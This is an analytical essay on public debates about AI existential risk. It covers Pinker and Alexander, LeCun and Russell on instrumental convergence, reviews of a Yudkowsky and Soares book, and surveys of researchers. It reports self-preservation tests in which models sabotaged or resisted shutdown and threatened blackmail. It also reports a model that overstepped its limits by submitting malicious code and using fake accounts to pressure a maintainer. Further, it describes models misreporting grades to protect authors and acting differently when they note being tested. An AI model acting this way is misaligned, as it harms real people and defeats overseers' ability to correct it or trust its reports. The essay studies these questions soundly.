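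It is not enough for the other four. A machine can be cleverer than people without having aims that conflict with theirs, and Alexander's sentence is about how much the argument assumes about intelligence. A critic who quoted it as Alexander's entire case would be misreading him. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Alexander also argues that machines can acquire goals their builders never intended, and that people will hand them power.

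Alexander misdescribed Pinker as well. He wrote that at each stage Pinker seemed to think it implausible that AI would become any more intelligent than it already was. But in 2022 Pinker had predicted better and better gadgets. When asked whether larger models would stop making the blunders Gary Marcus had found in GPT-3, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Alexander's paraphrase, that Pinker "guessed that it wouldn't", is more definite than Pinker's answer.

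Even so, Pinker's forecasts have proved inaccurate. GPT-4 could do the sums that had defeated GPT-3, and by October 2026 Alexander could add that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In the same 2022 essay, Pinker observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. Within a year people were using ChatGPT for all three. These errors about progress do not show that he is wrong about extinction, but they weaken the objection that little can be learned about future machines from a general measure of intelligence.

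Alexander also accused Pinker of contributing mainly personal attacks, or repeating other people's, such as the suggestion that men fear AI because they are men. Pinker replied that his main contribution had been arguments. The essays he wrote for Aaronson support him, since they discuss intelligence rather than the people who worry about AI. His 2023 remarks support him less, because they mix an objection to the reasoning with a jibe about who belongs to the "AI-existential-threat" community.

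### Pinker's long answer

Pinker's second reply, on 23 November, was a much longer essay. Its first heading, "Really? Really?", comes from Alexander's letter. Alexander had imagined reading Pinker's words aloud to him and asking that question after every sentence. Pinker used the same method on Alexander, starting with the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write.

| Date | What Pinker attacked | Whose claim it was |
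|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A brilliant AI that misunderstands its instructions | Not Bostrom's, whose AI may understand them |
| June 2022 | An omnipotent superintelligence | Not Aaronson's, whose example is a faster Einstein |
| June 2022 | An AI with a single crude goal | Close to Bostrom's paperclip example of 2003 |
| September 2026 | A paperclip maximiser that consumes human bodies | Close to Bostrom's example, but not part of Alexander's reply |
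| September 2026 | A superintelligence with perfect omniscience | Neither Aaronson's nor Alexander's |
| November 2026 | An AI that kills people because they are in its way | Alexander and his co-authors', in one of two endings |

*AI 2027* was a fairer target for Pinker than the earlier ones, because his opponent had put his name to it. In its scenario, nobody tells the AI to make paperclips, and the AI isn't after the atoms in human bodies. Pinker's earlier point about the need for experiments also has more force here than against Alexander's letter. To infect almost everyone with a dozen new biological weapons that all work the first time, an AI would need a great deal of knowledge about human bodies that is hard to get without testing.

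Pinker made a mistake about the date. After giving Alexander's odds of human extinction, he writes that Alexander "has not given dates", but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year the authors thought most likely when they published. Readers will take this to mean the most likely year for extinction, but it was the most likely year for AGI. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, people die in mid-2030.

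Alexander's own dates are later still. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) listed his views so that he could refer people to them after someone had misinterpreted him. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, these figures imply a new median of about 2039 or 2040, assuming the chance is spread evenly between 2034 and 2045. The scenario could therefore look wrong at the end of 2027 without this counting much against Alexander's own forecast. Pinker knew of the post, since he links to it for one of the two estimates of extinction.

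Alexander's defence that his case needs only smarter AI does not answer Pinker's objections to the scenario, because Alexander published both the short argument and the scenario. If he responded to criticism of the weapons and the drones by pointing to the short argument, that would be what Aikin and Casey call an iron man, unless he also admitted that the scenario adds claims the short argument does not need. Pinker would also still have to answer the short argument, even if he refuted the drones.

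Robbins's account is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who awards points to both Pinker and Alexander, so it is a better guide to their topics than to who won. According to it, they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This oversimplifies Alexander's position on a ban, because Robbins also has him say that if alignment research fails, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker dismisses estimates of the odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points", much as Bender and Hanna dismiss p(doom).

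Four days after publishing his essay, Pinker was a guest on the sceptic Michael Shermer's podcast. The description of the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), includes the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Bostrom does not assume in his argument that it does.

At least one disagreement that Robbins reports does not depend on a misreading, because Pinker and Alexander are both discussing the fourth step of the argument and the same machines. Pinker points out that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, and regards this dependence as insurance against catastrophe. Alexander expects people themselves to give the machines control of the chips and electricity.

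## Exchanges that located the point of disagreement

Pinker and Alexander exchanged two open letters and a long essay before they were disagreeing about the same step of the argument and discussing the same kind of machine. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell reached that point in a single Facebook thread in 2019. Some reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have since done so too, as have proponents of two rival views of AI's future, though the disputed step was not the same in every case.

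### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments that followed when LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American. LeCun and Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive "any more than horns do". LeCun had also told the BBC that robots would lack drives such as self-preservation because nobody would build them in. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that people were worried about instrumental convergence, not built-in drives, and had never seen LeCun address that concern.

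Russell then described a tiny imaginary world in which a machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The machine's best policy is to press the button, although nobody has given it any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a chance *p* that the human switches the machine off, leaving the button alone is worth 1 − *p* and pressing it is worth 1. The machine should therefore press the button however small *p* is.

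LeCun and Zador replied, in effect, that a real machine would have other reasons not to attack people. Zador said that people might retaliate, and LeCun said that designers would put safeguards in the objective. Let *r* be the chance that retaliation stops the machine, and *c* the designers' penalty for pressing the button. Pressing is now worth 1 − *r* − *c*, so the machine presses only if *p* is greater than *r* + *c*. If the human has a 1 per cent chance of switching the machine off, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to protect them.

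Russell was right about the machine he described, and LeCun was right that a small change would make it harmless. The harder question is whether designers can find the right penalty for every harmful act available to a system much cleverer than they are. If they penalise the button but forget the door, the machine can lock the human out. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to list, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right. Alexander Turner later complained that nobody in the thread had asked how likely it is that, given the objectives a system might have, seeking power would be its best policy or the one it learned.

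LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence, but that it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to leave out safeguards. He said people do not build cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would win "every time", because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador had suggested something similar, and Russell joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Yoshua Bengio took Russell to mean that the guard machines might be misaligned too, and would be armed.

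LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this supported his own argument, since a hugely powerful system had been running with the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, because people did make the mistake and later corrected it, but the system could not resist the correction.

By the end, the participants had made some concessions. Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved, though he still thought killer robots were a distraction. Russell accepted that Facebook had been able to reset its objective. LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee everything a set of incentives will lead to, so objectives must be changeable, and people must change them when bad effects appear. This was close to Russell's earlier statement that there was no hope of working out the right values in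 advance and installing them.

LeCun then suggested that they differed over the risk of accidentally building systems that had badly designed, "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives and were powerful enough to threaten humanity.

Much of the dispute is about that "somehow". Instrumental convergence is one reason to expect a machine to resist changes to its objective. LeCun compared changing a machine's objective to modifying its firmware, but he didn't explain why a very capable machine would allow it. In his answer to LeCun's list, Bengio raised the related worry that as systems become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and the mistakes do more harm, so people have less time to react.

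Bengio also thought the two sides might differ in how much risk they would accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. The remaining 0.1 per cent chance of failure is 10,000 times the limit that Price later derived from air travel, so people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to worry.

### What later tests add

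In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task and could not depart from it. Companies now sell agents that plan and act on their own for long stretches, and researchers have tested what these agents do when instructions interfere with their tasks.

The unsigned research report *Instrumental Convergence* describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than 90 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. Rates like Grok's depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, so they are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use.

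*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a later case that involved real people. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to the institute, no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

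These results count against LeCun and Zador's article, since nobody tried to give these systems a drive to survive or dominate. They are weaker evidence for Russell's explanation, because a language model may resist shutdown as a means of finishing its task, or it may be imitating the many stories about rebellious machines in its training data.

The evidence is also mixed on whether people can correct a badly behaved system in time. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's tests, which is the sort of repair LeCun predicted. But their output also mentioned being in a test more often, so some of the improvement might disappear outside one. Specialists in AI safety had also run a model with its safeguards off while it was connected to the real world. They had reasons for doing so, but the incident is still a reason to be less confident than LeCun that people will correct such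 systems in time.

### One try or many

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* worry about superintelligent AI themselves, so they didn't need to argue about whether it was possible. One of them, Clara Collier, objected mainly to the claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". In *More Was Possible*, she argued that this claim depends on a fast take-off, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. If progress is continuous, she wrote, people will have more than one shot, because they can learn from weaker systems. The book gives fast take-off only two sentences and does not defend it.

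Collier also noticed that the book gives new reasons for an old conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares now trace AI's alien values to the way developers train it, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. This is a fair reason to ask how much the facts about training contribute to the argument. It does not show that the conclusion is wrong, since both methods could produce alien values.

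Yudkowsky responded to an early version of Collier's review by saying that his arguments did not depend on fast take-off. Collier included his response in the review and said she disagreed because she found it very hard to believe that doom was certain without a radical discontinuity.

Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, defended their position in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He asked which points in an eight-point summary of their book, written by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, needed a fast take-off. He thought the first four clearly did not, and guessed that Collier had in mind the fifth, that people get only one chance. Harms compared this to having time for only one attempt to deflect an approaching asteroid. Everything people have learned about spacecraft is relevant, but a miss still kills everyone. In his view, studying today's AI is useful but will not be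 enough.

Harms and Collier used "one shot" in different senses. Harms meant that the first misaligned system able to take over the world will do so, even if progress is gradual. Collier meant that people would have no relevant practice, which gradual progress would give them. Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people on the Moon, but earlier crews had rehearsed almost everything else. So Harms is right that there may be only one real test, and Collier is right that this alone doesn't make failure nearly certain. The chance of failure depends on how closely the rehearsals resemble the real test.

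Bensinger, who had argued with Loosemore about the dopamine drip, gave a reason to think they would not resemble it closely. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but tests done while the general is too weak to win a coup are a poor guide to what he will do once he could win one.

Bensinger was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had reviewed the book on X. MacAskill thinks people would first align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on, so they would not have to align a superintelligence by themselves. Bensinger expected almost nothing from this. He argued that an AI too weak to notice that its own goals differ from people's is probably too weak to solve the alignment problem, and that a stronger one may not want to help.

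A small disagreement about each step of such a process can become a large one about the result. Suppose ten generations of AI separate today's systems from superintelligence. A 99 per cent chance of getting through each generation safely gives people about a 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten (0.99¹⁰), while an 80 per cent chance each time gives them about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). Bensinger's example of the general suggests instead that one step is far more dangerous than the rest.

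This exchange began with a misreading. Bensinger thought that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to let the companies race, and that he opposed government monitoring of AI computing. Other researchers who knew MacAskill's views told Bensinger he had got them wrong, and he added notes to his post. MacAskill admitted he had worded one sentence badly, and said the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable. He put the risk at about 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition.

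The remaining disagreement was about confidence. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so sure that all present work, including help from AI, will make no real difference without a worldwide halt, if the claim is only that this work is insufficient. Neither Harms nor Bensinger gave an answer that justifies near-certainty, though their arguments do make it reasonable to expect that some lessons will not carry over.

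Expectations about how hard people will try also matter here. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". LeCun had assumed that people would work as hard on alignment as car makers do on brakes. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's view of the technical problem could still be less pessimistic than he is if they expected a more serious effort.

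Transformer's *Book Review* asks why humans keep monkeys around if powerful beings eliminate whatever is in their way, but it objects more to the book's style, which it finds smug and tortuous. The style doesn't determine whether the argument is right. Scott Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to the public, although Collier reports that both were much less certain of its main claims. Collier thought the details mattered too much to recommend the book despite such doubts, because different accounts of a takeover call for different research and policies.

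The review in the newsletter Changing Lanes, *Book Review*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. The reviewer argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter republished the review, the reviewer added evidence that might count against this objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when they learned that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the author, and 3 per cent of the time when a good grade would. They were apparently trying to protect the author, even if that made their grades less accurate. This is some evidence of a preference, but far from evidence of a lasting goal that a system would plan for years to achieve.

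### Two forecasts side by side

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their main idea, which is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. They argued that many of the limits on its power are outside the system, such as laws, habits and slow-moving organisations, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore did not treat the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as evidence for their view, and would not treat a breakthrough as evidence against it.

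Alexander wrote a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who felt that it mostly talked past them. One crux for him was whether AI would improve itself. They had barely discussed this because they thought the external limits would remain even if it did. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution to have perfected human forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor had based their prediction on what people can do with their tools, including AI. They decided against a point-by-point reply because they expected to talk past him in turn.

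They had found moderated conversations more productive, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. People could ask "stupid questions" because they knew the recording would be edited before it became public. In July 2025 Kapoor also attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they agreed that it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement and defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

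| Topic | Both sides | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Before it, AI is a normal technology; if it arrives within a decade, things will not be normal | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, because it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Some tests show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores say little about jobs; people will still be better at many for at least 50 years |
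| Misalignment | Unsolved; treat every system as possibly misaligned | Solving it is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Solving it helps, but other controls can manage the effects |
| AI improving AI | Dangerous if it happens quickly and in secret | Expect rapid gains | Expect outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data |

They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments need more technical expertise.

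Surprisingly, both sides expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current course, often in ways that evaluations miss. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept much of the second step of the AI risk argument, which LeCun had rejected. They mainly dispute the fourth step, writing in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. A study measuring how well controls hold as the controlled system gets stronger would bear directly on this dispute.

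However, agreement between the two sides is not evidence that they are right. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but if mathematics counts as science, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem proved them wrong within a year.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have been more explicit than their opponents about what would count against their view. They accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems), and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole picture. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal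 assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Without an agreed test, people could argue for years about whether an assistant had met that standard.

*Common Ground* does not name an equivalent observation for the *AI 2027* side, though one reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The *AI 2027* authors do change their dates in response to evidence. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. But a later date is compatible with the rest of their view. They treat tests of AI research ability as important evidence, so a long stall on those tests ought to count against their view, though they do not say how long.

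A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor had moved closer to Alexander's crux. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They think most existing tests are misleading because they use tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their first trials, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models. If the papers begin to pass, that will be evidence against their view of AI progress. Continued rejections would be weaker evidence for that view, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions.

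Kapoor and colleagues also chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years share a corner with some of the industry's strongest critics, since both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. In the opposite corner are people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both AI and the obstacles seriously. For example, they agree that clinical trials will limit how fast AI can cure diseases, but they ask how to make trials faster.

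The chart shows why an optimist and a pessimist can share most of their premises. But neither axis concerns misalignment, so the chart cannot show who is worried. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, take institutions very seriously and are pessimists.

### A third person

Length does not explain why these exchanges located the point of disagreement. LeCun stated his disagreement with Russell in a Facebook comment, while much of Pinker's long essay was about a scenario. Shared reading helped Harms and Collier, who both knew Yudkowsky's older work well, but LeCun and Russell located their disagreement even though they began with very different ideas of what they were arguing about.

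More often, a third party restated the argument. Bengio summarised the thread partway through, and Zador and LeCun corrected or accepted parts of his summary. Harms worked from Wildeford's list of the book's claims instead of his own. Friends of MacAskill explained his views to Bensinger, and Carlini wrote the first draft of the joint statement. No third party did this in Etzioni's exchange with Dafoe and Russell or in Pinker and Alexander's open letters.

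The participants also granted premises to find the next disagreement. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, Collier accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that alignment is unsolved. These concessions may have depended as much on the people as on the format. People who agree to spend two days in a workshop with their opponents are probably easier to reason with than those who don't, and some of the participants already held similar views. The same mediator might have achieved much less with Pinker and Alexander.

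Finding the disagreement did not settle it, and Turner thought that nobody in the 2019 thread had significantly changed their mind. It is more worrying that Kapoor and Larsen failed to find near-term disagreements. If both sides predict much the same events until shortly before strong AGI, those events cannot show who is right, and *AI 2027* predicts little time to act after that.

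## What surveys show about who knows which argument

Most AI researchers never take part in exchanges like those between Russell and LeCun or Harms and Collier. Yampolskiy has accused many sceptics of not knowing the literature, and if he is right, much of the scepticism might disappear once researchers encountered the scholarly version of the argument. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises", but the data support a weaker claim.

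### Who knows the terms

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Two-thirds were academics and about 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. The percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 answers better than 111, which would mean eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

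Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) and 33 per cent for the alignment problem. But the figure was also above 40 per cent for two of the machine-learning terms, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields. Experts can evidently work without knowing every term in their own field, so it is unsurprising that many don't know terms from a neighbouring one.

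Field writes in the abstract and discussion that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is a mistake. According to the results section, 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well. More than 37 per cent had heard of it, because 37 per cent knew at least a little about it and some of the other 63 per cent had heard of it but knew no more.

People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.23). Familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Field nevertheless writes in the conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern.

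One of the larger gaps was over the claim that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 15 per cent of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. However, the 15 per cent is about four people out of 26. None of the safety researchers can have agreed, because their average answer was too low. If seven of the 26 were safety researchers, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21 per cent. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing people who know the term because they work on AI safety with people who don't work on it.

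Field did not test anyone on the critics' arguments, so the survey can't show whether worried researchers know the best objections to their own view. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms.

### Knowing an idea without its name

At most 37 per cent of respondents knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. At least 14 per cent therefore expected such drives without knowing the term. The survey did not cover their reasons. Some may have worked out the idea themselves, and others may have picked it up from films in which machines want to survive without any stated reason.

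The average answers suggest where the groups disagree. On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
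| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ little over self-preservation, which is close to what the unfamiliar term "instrumental convergence" means. They differ much more over whether today's methods lead to AGI, which belongs to the first step of the argument, and whether people could switch off a dangerous system, which belongs to the fourth. The sample has too few safety researchers to support a firm conclusion. But if the pattern is real, explaining instrumental convergence to the sceptics would mostly give them a reason for something many of them already believe.

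Of the respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 per cent said that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

Field also asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, and printed a selection of the answers. One respondent named the belief that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies", which isn't a premise of any of the scholarly arguments. Another, whose view is close to Kasirzadeh's, named the belief that the danger comes from rogue AI instead of slow harms that accumulate. So at least some of these experts had come across a version of the argument, though not necessarily the one safety researchers would give.

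### Five minutes of reading

If people are sceptical because they have not met the argument, reading it should change some minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that summarises the alignment problem;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future;
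- an article from the magazine Wired about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically clear. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

The test was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text. Ratings after reading would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale between two groups of that size to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading could detect somewhat smaller changes, but probably not the modest shift one might expect from five minutes of reading.

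Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and resist changing them. If so, learning the research presumably wouldn't change their minds, which fits badly with the suggestion that they are sceptical because they don't know it. The readers' comments suggest a simpler explanation, that some of them had objections. One complained about predictions of "OOM-level improvements" (tenfold gains in computing or efficiency), and another about extrapolating from a graph. These are reasonable objections to a forecast of rapid progress, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such a forecast.

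### Researchers who heard the argument in person

Vael Gates gave AI researchers more time, interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented them with two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them. These are close to the second and third steps of the AI risk argument.

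The researchers were divided on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Some said that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would design an objective that created such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. LeCun had raised similar objections with Russell in 2019.

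These people had just heard the argument and gave reasons against its premises, so unfamiliarity may be part of the explanation for their doubts but cannot be all of it. Of the 97 people, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty said at some point that humanity would never build AGI, but nine of them also estimated when it might arrive, and some seem to have changed their minds as they talked.

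Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Nearly everyone answered the follow-up, so these figures do not come only from the most enthusiastic. But a "lasting effect" could be greater scepticism, and there was no comparison group. During the interviews, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have changed theirs.

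### How worried AI researchers are

Gates's interviews took place before ChatGPT, and concern may have grown since. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the 2024 survey that Alexander cited against the charge of a corporate plot. As he reports, more than half of the researchers gave extinction or a similar loss of power at least a 10 per cent chance, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In the 2023 round, 38 to 51 per cent gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording, so the increase may be small.

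A different survey from the summer of 2024 seems to contradict this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

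The two results are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about malicious use, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special insight into the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a good reason not to use their answers as forecasts. But asking people what worries them most can't show how many of them take extinction seriously. One respondent dismissed a "SkyNet-like scenario", named after the machine in the *Terminator* films, and so rejected the film version of the argument.

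Most of the people invited to each survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to about 4 per cent of the people they invited. Katja Grace gives a response rate of 15 per cent for the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

People who are worried about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, Paul Christiano supposed that they were three times as likely to respond. If *p* is the true share of researchers who give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, their share in the survey would then be 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*). A survey share of 40 per cent would mean a true share of about 18 per cent, which Christiano rounded to 20. A survey share of 50 per cent would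 mean a true share of 25 per cent.

A bias that large is unlikely. According to AI Impacts, the invitation to its 2023 survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Even a quarter of the field would be too many for a critic to dismiss as a fringe.

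*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though not necessarily because they feared extinction.

### Whether those who know more worry more

The correlation in Field's survey has several possible explanations. Learning the argument might make people worried, or worried people might go on to learn the vocabulary. Or, as Trammell suggested, unconvinced people might stop reading before they learn it.

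AI Impacts has a more direct test of whether unfamiliarity leads to scepticism. In 2023 it asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most discussed the subject a few times. On the whole, they did not dismiss the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group.

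Equal medians do not prove that thinking about the subject makes no difference, because they can hide a gap. Suppose six researchers who have thought little about it answer 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10 per cent, and four who have thought a lot answer 5, 10, 10 and 20. The median is 5 per cent for the first six and for all ten, but 10 per cent for the other four. The result still counts against the view that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument, since many people who barely know it already give a figure close to Carlsmith's original estimate.

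Survey results can depend far more on who attends an event than on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. One likely reason for the high median is that people who are already worried go to events about AI risk, though the question was also worded a little differently from the one in the 2023 survey. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They almost certainly knew the arguments better than the Harvard audience, yet their median was lower. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that worry keeps rising with knowledge.

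Trammell's account also has a weakness. One reader of his essay objected that people who keep reading also come across weaker arguments and counterarguments, so if the claim is false, the best-read people might end up rejecting it. Some well-read people, such as Thorstad and Gallow, do reject parts of it. Selection can explain why such people are rare among those who know the literature, but not why they disagree.

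O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. Field explains AI researchers' doubts about AI risk in much the same way. The explanation probably holds for some of them, but Field's survey measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Better evidence would come from giving people arguments they had not met and seeing whether they changed their minds. Gates and Burns tried this with readings, and another team tried it with forecasters in a debate.

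## Experiments that had the two sides read and debate

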